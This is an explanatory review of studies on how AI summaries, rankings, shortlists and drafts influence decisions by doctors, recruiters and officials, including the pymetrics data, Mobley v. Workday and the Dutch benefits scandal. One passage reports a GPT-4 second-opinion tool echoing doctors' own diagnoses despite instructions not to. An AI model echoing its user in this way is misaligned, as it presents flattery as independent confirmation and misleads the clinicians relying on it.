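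Trials in working hospitals have similar gaps. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 physicians used AI summaries of the hospital course, the part of a discharge document that recounts the patient's stay. A pilot this small can test whether doctors find a tool usable, but is unlikely to detect a small change in their decisions. The Los Angeles trial of Epic's chart summaries is much larger, but its main outcome is clinicians' workload, and even a clear reduction in workload would not show whether they treated patients differently.

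One reason it is hard to study whether summaries change decisions is that trials may need many patients. If a summary tool raised the share of patients who get a certain drug from 50 to 55 per cent, the standard formula shows that researchers would need nearly 1,600 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and more if each doctor treated many of them. They would then have to work out whether the extra prescriptions were right. Counting errors or minutes is far easier. Unusually, the PreA chatbot trial compared the decisions of doctors with and without the tool. It found no significant difference.

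Governments often invite public comments before changing the law, and some use AI to summarise the replies, which can number in the thousands. The British government's tool Consult finds themes in the replies and sorts each reply under them. The Scottish government tried it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and officials checked the themes.

Comparing the software's sorting with that of officials is a sensible test, but a summary can pass it and still mislead a minister. If 300 people copy their reply from a campaign's website and one reply comes from the only hospital that treats botched procedures, a list of themes by frequency will put the campaign's points first. Every reply may be under the correct heading, but the minister won't see who said what, which might matter more than the count. Officials who write such a summary also have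 to choose what to put first, so the fair comparison is with their version, not with a minister reading all 2,000 replies.

### From shoppers to professionals

Most of the direct evidence that summaries change decisions comes from people shopping or reading about food. Alessa told Live Science that framing could also matter in healthcare documents and school admissions, and told the university that the effect in high-stakes settings "could be much more extreme". These are still predictions, because neither the purchase experiment nor the two studies of placement tested professionals.

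The effects would probably be smaller for professionals. A doctor knows that anticoagulants cause bleeding, and may ask about falls even if the summary does not mention them. In the search experiment, people who knew more about the topic were harder to sway with a list of benefits. Professionals also have to answer for their decisions, unlike participants choosing garbage bags in a study.

Other differences suggest that professionals could be influenced more than shoppers. A shopper can skim four reviews in a minute, while a patient's record may run to 200,000 words. Expertise also only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Framing probably affects professionals in the same direction as shoppers, but the size of the effect could be quite different, so a figure such as 31 percentage points should not be applied to hospitals.

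Access to the original text probably matters most. Participants in the placement study corrected their first impression after reading the reviews, but the researchers had given them the reviews to read. A doctor at NYU Langone sees the summary when opening the chart and then has to decide whether to read further. In the invented case, a doctor who opened the full record would soon find the two falls, but the stroke summary gives no reason to look for them.

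## Do AI rankings and shortlists decide who gets considered?

A ranking affects whether anyone opens a patient's chart, because people tend to read a list from the top and stop when they run out of time. A slanted summary differs in that the doctor reading it has at least opened the chart.

### How a score becomes a cut-off

A ranking starts with a score, and the score depends on what the developers chose to compare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiring-software company pymetrics scored applicants, and analyses four years of the results. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already in the job from those of random profiles in its database. An applicant's score,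 between 0 and 1, reflected how closely their play resembled that of current staff. The researchers had no data on whether such people are the best at the job.

Sorting applicants by score hides the distances between their scores. Applicants with 0.81 and 0.80 can end up one place apart, and so can applicants with 0.80 and 0.60. When the scores are uncertain, the order can be close to arbitrary. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compared rankings based on a single score with sets of ranks that allow for uncertainty. Agreement between the two, where 1 means identical lists, was 0.71 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, 0.22 for a software developer job and 0.03 for a bank's digital recruitment scheme.

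Then someone has to draw a line. pymetrics recommended everyone with a score above 0.5, which was 58 per cent of applicants on average. A typical position drew about 2,400 applications, so around 1,400 people passed, still far more than a recruiter can read with care. Some clients asked for finer grades, such as five tiers. Where the employer stops reading then depends on staff time:

applications read = time available ÷ time per application

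A recruiter who has ten hours and spends three minutes on each application can read the top 200 of the 2,400, or about 8 per cent. The recruiter will read the application ranked 150th. If twice as many similar people apply, the same applicant will probably rank around 300th and go unread, although their merit hasn't changed. A second recruiter would move the cutoff to 400, but nothing in the scores indicates that the good applicants end at either point.

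### Position and quality

Position effects are the extra attention that items near the top of a list get, whatever their quality. They are hard to measure because a good ranking puts better items at the top, and people would choose those items anyway. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for short-term jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the listing in sixteenth place as a favourite than the one in first. But the platform had not shuffled the order, so the difference may partly reflect worse listings further down.

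For about a third of the searches in the data behind *The Power of Rankings*, the travel site Expedia showed hotels in random order, so a hotel at the top was no better on average than one at the bottom. Position still affected which hotels people looked at, but it had no effect on whether they booked a hotel once they had looked at it.

If recruiters behave the same way, few would open an application ranked near the bottom, though those who did would read it fairly. Training recruiters to judge applications more fairly would then do little for that applicant.

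Some researchers therefore measure fairness by exposure, the share of attention that a place in the list brings, as well as by who gets selected. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the idea to work by Singh and Joachims in 2018. One common formula comes from research on search engines:

exposure = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

If the attention that first place gets is set at 1.00, second place gets 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. An applicant who scores 0.80 and ranks second could therefore get more than a third less attention than one who scores 0.81 and ranks first, although their scores differ by only about 1 per cent. If small flaws in the scoring keep putting the same group just behind, that group loses much more attention than the gap in scores would suggest.

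Changing the order of a list of candidates can change who gets chosen. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes*, 1,079 Americans each picked four candidates from a list of ten, three of whom were women. Some saw the order used by TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and others saw a random order or one from a LinkedIn algorithm designed to rank groups more fairly. Women were picked more often with the fairer ranking, but the size of the increase depended on the job and the candidates.

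Position in a ranking also matters less when people have time to read the whole list. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) examined how rankings affect shortlists when there are fewer applications to read. According to Bommasani and colleagues, applicants in the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. A ranking of 2,400 people determines much of the selection, whereas a ranking of 20 is closer to advice.

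### The University of Washington hiring experiment

Many systems also mark some candidates as recommended. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when those marks favour one race. The researchers asked Americans recruited online to choose three of five men to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth had a CV written for a different job. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student or ethnic associations, and used work histories that other people had rated as similarly good. Participants had four minutes for each set of five candidates.

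Everyone first chose without AI, then did three more rounds in random order with a simulated AI system. The system recommended the two groups equally in one round, moderately favoured one group in another and recommended only one group in the third. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which real language models had preferred White candidates, or reversed them. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. The researchers removed rounds in which people chose the unqualified man and rounds affected by a mistake in the recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds from 528 people.

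| What the AI recommended | Chose mostly White candidates, high-status jobs | Chose mostly White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Both groups equally | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| More White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| More non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

People showed no clear preference for either group without AI, but their choices shifted strongly toward whichever group the AI recommended more. The round without AI always came first, so practice could explain some of the change, but not much, because people also chose about evenly when the AI recommended both groups about equally.

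When the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, each White man had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the other qualified candidates about 55 per cent. This gap is large, but it falls short of the near-total exclusion that readers might infer from the 90 per cent figure. People had to pick three of five candidates, one of whom was unqualified, so a "mostly White" selection meant two White men and one other candidate.

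The candidates were also about equally good, so any one participant could follow the AI to break a tie without doing harm. Harm would arise only over many decisions, if every tie went the same way. The experiment does not show whether people would have followed the AI in passing over a clearly better candidate.

The results suggest that people accept bias even when it is obvious, since they largely followed an AI that recommended candidates of only one race. Participants who called the recommendations poor also became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White men for high-status jobs. HR Dive, however, quotes Kyra Wilson, the lead author, as saying that "unless bias is obvious", people were willing to accept it.

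Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status. They chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13 per cent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

All the CVs stayed on the screen, so this is evidence that people trusted the AI too much, not that it hid options from them. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. But a company could say it doesn't do this even if its staff spend four minutes on each shortlist or never look below the top 200.

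### Four million applications through one company's software

Field evidence is rare because hiring companies seldom share their data, but pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company had no right to veto the results.

The researchers first looked for racial gaps. American regulators may investigate when a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from White applicants passed, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers checked each position separately, Black applicants fell below the threshold in about one position in ten. Those positions received 26 per cent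 of all applications from Black applicants. Combining the positions had hidden these gaps, just as a company that recruited only male doctors and only female nurses could still report equal numbers of men and women overall.

Most applicants did not state their race, so the true size of the gaps is uncertain. The gaps also don't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify a test that some groups pass less often.

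The researchers then looked at people who had applied for several jobs. Among those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent failed to get a recommendation for any of them. If each position had turned down the average 42 per cent of applicants independently, the share would have been about 3 per cent:

0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.03

This comparison is rough because pass rates differ between positions, but a more careful calculation also found that applicants were repeatedly rejected more often than they would be if the decisions were independent. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent failed at all ten.

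pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so poor results could count against someone for most of a year. Different employers sometimes used the same model, and an applicant to two of them would then get the same score from both.

Differences between applicants may explain part of the pattern. Someone badly suited to office work may fail at ten offices even if ten different people judge the applications. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and rejections looked independent. But those researchers had written the applications to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from real differences between people,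 and Bommasani and colleagues accept that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

The researchers' own simulation also weakens the claim that software shuts some people out completely. They had pymetrics use 495 models to score 939 applicants from a random sample, and all of them passed at least 52, though passing only puts an applicant in the pile that a recruiter may read. But nobody applies for 495 kinds of job. When the researchers assumed that people applied more widely but still within related jobs, it took 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing everywhere to below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

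### Does it matter if everyone uses the same model?

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics exaggerate the harm of firms using the same hiring model. They point out that a shared model does not change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether the firms use one model or 90. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list.

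When firms use different models, people can still be left out in ways that are harder to see than when firms share one. A candidate whom every model ranks second may get no job, because each firm has a different favourite. If nobody knows anything about the models in advance, an individual is equally likely to miss out whether firms share a model or not. With three candidates and two jobs, the chance is one in three either way. A shared model could make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

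This is a good answer to the claim that shared models create unemployment, though it is less convincing about who ends up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan mostly analyse one round of hiring, but people look for work many times. With different models, someone who misses out this year may do better next year, while a single unchanged model could put the same person at the bottom each time. Hedden and Raghavan agree that some models could be biased against a particular group, in which case sharing one makes it more likely that the whole group misses out.

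A stronger objection, they argue, is that firms lose information. Using several different models can correct the mistakes of any one of them, and it makes firms more likely to try unusual candidates about whom little is known. A single system that combined many models could have the same advantages, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether Workday, which sells software that ranks job applicants, can be responsible for the results. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, after applying for 80 to 100 positions since 2018. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over pursue an age discrimination claim together, because Mobley had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's AI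 "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that the judge also found that a ranking could amount to a hiring recommendation, which bears on Workday's main defence that employers make the decisions.

According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, Workday failed in June 2026 to have claims under California law dismissed. In July it failed to get an immediate appeal against a ruling that let applicants bring disparate impact claims. These claims concern practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally.

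On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability discrimination, and to break up the group claiming age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that different employers switched on different features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

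This last argument is weak. Most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so applicants could describe the two groups of employers in the same way even if the software had changed who got through. The plaintiffs have a similar problem, because 100 rejections don't show what caused them. According to Bot Mutiny, the data that Workday handed over contains no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

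### Patients near the bottom of the list

Hospitals often learn what happened to patients the software ranked low, because those patients are still on the ward. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The score reached the alert level in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent.

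Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 1,030 of the 1,709 patients with low scores, presumably because they could see that these patients were ill. The other 679 did not get them in time. The study did not compare wards with and without the score, so it is unclear whether low scores made doctors slower. Only 183 of the patients whom the score correctly flagged had not already received prompt treatment. Epic has since revised the model.

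High risk scores can help patients when staff have time to act on them. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied an alert system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Remote nurses reviewed each alert before calling the ward. Patients who reached the alert level were about 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients in hospitals that had not yet switched the system on. The hospitals introduced the system in stages but not in random order, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. The programme also combined software with extra nurses, so the study can't show how much the ranking contributed.

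In radiology, software can move urgent scans up the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist, which pushes other scans down. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2021), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated such a queue. For patients with a collapsed lung, the average wait for a report fell from 80 minutes to 36. But their longest wait rose from about 15 hours to more than 21, because the software misclassified some of their scans as normal and kept putting newer cases ahead of them.

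This would not have been visible in an average. The researchers reduced the longest wait to about 16 hours by setting a time limit after which any scan moved to the front, whatever its score. They used a computer model of a department, so the results cover delays but not deaths. A low rank only delayed the reading, because a radiologist eventually read every scan, as in the Swedish mammography trial. Job applicants below the cut-off usually have no guarantee that a person will ever read their application.

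### A fraud score for Dutch parents

In fraud detection, the people ranked near the top are the ones at risk. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the likelihood of errors or fraud. Officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications, while most of the others went through automatically. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reports that the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor.

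Parents who were not flagged received their money without a review. If they were flagged, an official had to look for a problem, and Amnesty found that officials got no explanation of why the score was high. Because officials could not check the model's reason and dismiss it, they could only search the file until they found something, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Many families' files contain a small mistake.

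Such a system can also seem more accurate than it is. Suppose one application in ten contains a mistake, whatever the parents' nationality. If officials check 500 applications from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents, they find 50 mistakes in the foreign group and 10 in the Dutch group. A model that learns from these totals without accounting for how many applications were checked in each group will treat foreign parents as the greater risk.

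The model was only one cause of the scandal that followed, in which the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents and the government resigned in January 2021. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a small error could mean repaying a full year's benefit. A more lenient rule would have made the same flags much less harmful, but the score helped decide who faced the strict rule.

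### When people overrule a ranking, or a ranking finds more people

Staff do not always follow a score. In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave child welfare staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares how staff treated right and wrong scores and finds that they were less likely to follow the wrong ones, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a score. Unlike the Dutch officials, they had information of their own from the caller's account and the family's history.

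Overruling a ranking can also make the result worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used a test to grade applicants for low-skilled service jobs. On average, managers who more often hired against the test's advice ended up with workers who left sooner, though they may have had good reasons for some of these exceptions.

A ranking can also bring in people whom recruiters would have ignored. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes a field experiment at a technology company, where software picked some applicants whom human screeners would have turned down, including people without referrals or the usual credentials. These applicants did well in interviews with staff who did not know how the company had chosen them. But Bommasani and colleagues also cite work in which people who saw algorithmic recommendations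 made more discriminatory choices than people who judged alone.

The applicants in Cowgill's study got interviews because the company used the software to question its screeners' choices as well as to save them time. Employers that now use a system only to shorten the list could do the same, for example by using it to find promising applicants among those the recruiter has rejected.

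## Do first opinions and drafts from AI fix the outcome?

A doctor who opens a patient's chart may find that software has already suggested a diagnosis or drafted a reply to the patient's latest message. The doctor reads the software's answer before working out their own, so anchoring can affect the decision. Researchers have studied this effect by varying whether the person or the AI answers first and by observing what people do with AI drafts.

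### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then change them.

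When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered before seeing it. With so few participants, this difference is weak evidence by itself.

A more convincing comparison uses findings close to the AI's threshold for flagging. The AI flagged a finding only if its confidence score was 60 per cent or more, and findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike on an X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's output, the jump was 15 points, from 25 to 40 per cent. That group hardly ever changed its answers afterwards, so its jump probably reflects real differences between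 the X-rays. The other 13 points of the first group's jump are a rough measure of the flag's effect.

The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, where the two groups agreed with the flags 67 and 65 per cent of the time. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have looked harder when an animal's life was at stake.

Answering first did not make the radiologists more accurate. They were right 90 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the other group and 94 per cent for the AI alone. They changed only 5 per cent of the answers that differed from the AI's, so they kept many mistakes the AI could have corrected. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first seems to have protected them from the AI's influence partly by making them reluctant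 to reconsider at all.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in March 2026, reports a Stanford-led trial in which 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. For 27 doctors, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before they answered. The other 43 first answered with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the system, read its response and decided whether to revise.

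| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors who saw the AI second scored 75 per cent on their initial answers, before they had its help. The three-point difference between seeing the AI first and seeing it second could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care most directly, doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher. These results don't support the idea that an early AI answer makes doctors' decisions worse, though Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

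The doctor's answer can also anchor the AI, which may have made the AI less useful as a second opinion. Although the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer, in a sample of 58 cases its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them, compared with 3 per cent when it had not.

This resembles the sycophancy that Goodman feared in chart summaries. If the AI lists pneumonia because the doctor mentioned it, the doctor may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The veterinary study avoided this because the AI answered without seeing the radiologists' answers. A hospital could do the same by generating the AI's answer before the doctor enters a diagnosis, and showing it to the doctor afterwards.

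Second opinions still helped more often than they hurt. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 doctors never asked the AI a follow-up question, but all 14 changed at least one answer after reading its response.

The trial used the same cases as Goh and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working for the better result. That may have helped, but their doctors also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier experiment.

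### Skin diseases and persuasive explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to worry about seeing the AI's output first. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) both describe this study, so they are not separate evidence.

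In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care doctors named skin diseases from photographs. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on about ten of them. Some participants got only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also got a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. Everyone answered twice. In half of the study's conditions, people saw the AI's output before their first answer and answered again later with it hidden. In the other half, they answered on their own first and again after seeing the AI's output.

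Whether the AI went first made no clear difference to final accuracy among doctors or the public, but it did seem to affect how much people relied on the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among doctors who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Among the public, the average increase across all formats was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance.

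The figure for doctors is uncertain because the groups were small. The researchers divided 153 doctors among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four doctors.

The measure also confuses deference with lack of skill. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. A doctor with that accuracy would get two images wrong 78 per cent of the time even without seeing any AI advice:

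0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 0.78

Many doctors could therefore count as deferential just because the two or so cases the AI got wrong were too hard for them. Random assignment should have spread these doctors evenly between the two orders, but the groups were so small that it may not have.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that incorrect AI advice did not mislead doctors. This is less reassuring given their low starting accuracy, which left little room for a drop. The public started at about 70 per cent, so they had more accuracy to lose. Wrong advice with a written explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 points for a wrong answer alone. Correct advice with a written explanation raised it by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone.

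### Why more deference can leave accuracy unchanged

People who rely more on an AI gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong. The effect of showing the AI's answer first is therefore:

net effect = (share of AI answers that are right × gain when right) − (share that are wrong × loss when wrong)

The veterinary study provides rough numbers. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree, radiologists who saw the AI first were 2 points more accurate when it was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 94 per cent of the time, as it was across all findings, showing it first adds about 1.6 points:

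(0.94 × 2) − (0.06 × 4) ≈ 1.6

If the AI were right only half the time, the same reliance would lower accuracy by one point. It would have no net effect if the AI were right two-thirds of the time. This calculation is only an illustration because its inputs come from small and uncertain differences, but it shows how presenting the AI's output first can increase deference without lowering average accuracy. With today's stronger models, the calculation is more favourable to presenting the AI's output first.

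A patient whose case the AI gets wrong may be worse off if the doctor sees the AI's opinion first, even if patients as a group are better off. A hospital that wants the best average result may therefore choose a different order from a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's rare mistakes.

Answering first doesn't always make people resist the AI either. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about 33 per cent of the time, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did. Expertise may explain the difference, since the radiologists were doing their own job and most people have no training in judging the average emotion of a group of faces.

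### Suggestions during a consultation

In a live consultation, it can be hard to tell whether the doctor or the AI gives the first opinion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctor's questions determined what information the AI received about the patient, and the AI's list could then influence what the doctor asked next.

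Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. To measure overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the consultations without AI support but hid its suggestions from the doctors. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent if not.

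Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the AI's suggestion, so seeing it may explain only the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance. The assisted consultations alone might have suggested that the AI misled doctors more than half the time. Hiding the suggestions in some consultations is still a useful way to check for decoupling.

The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let doctors in either group consult other sources. The comparison group therefore had less help than doctors normally have. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

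### Four errors in 18 drafts

A diagnosis gives the doctor an answer to consider, but a draft also supplies the words to send. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors that the researchers had chosen for the test. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

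- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

For each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to make an adequate correction, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average, although 90 per cent of them called the drafts trustworthy.

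These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without checking it thoroughly. If 13 to 15 doctors missed an error and seven to nine sent the draft unchanged, then four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would wrongly classify these doctors as careful reviewers.

Doctors could read the patient's message in every case, so they could have noticed the warning signs of a clot. The problem was too much trust in the AI, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, not missing information. But all 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the clot or the child's illness when writing the reply themselves.

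### How often doctors use the drafts

In real clinics, health professionals can ignore an AI draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used the drafts 19.4 per cent of the time. Changing the model's instructions raised use from 12 to 20 per cent.

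The system also drafted replies to the 80 per cent of messages that received no reply. The 19.4 per cent is a low rate only if it refers to messages that staff answered. If it covered every draft, staff would have started almost every reply from a draft.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of which measured the use of AI drafts in working clinics. Rates of use ranged from 12 per cent in one study to about 36 per cent in the later stage of another. In the second study, doctors used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with few or no changes.

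That is very different from the 35 to 45 per cent of faulty drafts that Biro's doctors sent unedited. One reason may be that Biro and colleagues asked their doctors to review drafts, whereas doctors in a clinic can discard a poor one. Clinic doctors who use a draft have probably picked one that already looks right, so we should expect them to change it less than they would an average draft.

### Editing and time

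*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much clinicians would need to edit AI drafts, but did not observe anyone editing. The Dartmouth team compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Software matched the content sentence by sentence and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into their own reply.

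The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance, covered 43 per cent of what the clinician had written, but only 20 per cent of its draft matched the clinician's reply. A clinician who wanted to send exactly that reply would have to delete the other 80 per cent. The researchers combined the two figures into a score of 26 per cent using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. They interpret the score as a 26 per cent reduction in editing.

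That interpretation assumes that additions and deletions take equal effort, but deciding what is missing may take much longer than deleting an unnecessary sentence. The researchers also counted every difference from one clinician's reply as an edit, although the clinician might have been happy to send the draft's version.

When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it reduced the estimated editing by 24 per cent, about the same as the best AI. Clinicians evidently differ a lot in how they answer the same patient, so a small reduction doesn't show that the AI's draft was bad.

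Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing messages themselves. The researchers did not measure editing time, which the university lists as a subject for future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages but might lose time on a draft that needs a lot of changes.

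Studies in clinics show that AI-drafted replies to patients save little or no time. In New York, drafts shortened the time to answer a message by 6.76 per cent, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. However, staff took slightly more steps. In one study in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

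### What carries over from the draft

The content of a draft matters more to the patient than the time it saves. Seegmiller and colleagues found a large difference in the kind of reply that models and clinicians wrote. These figures are for the smaller models in the study, without special training or guidance:

| What the reply contained | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
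| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% |

The AI tended to answer where a clinician would have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, but if a busy doctor had sent it without adding the question about pregnancy, the patient might have changed her diet and not written again.

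Training the models on examples designed around these themes raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29 per cent, so developers can reduce this fault.

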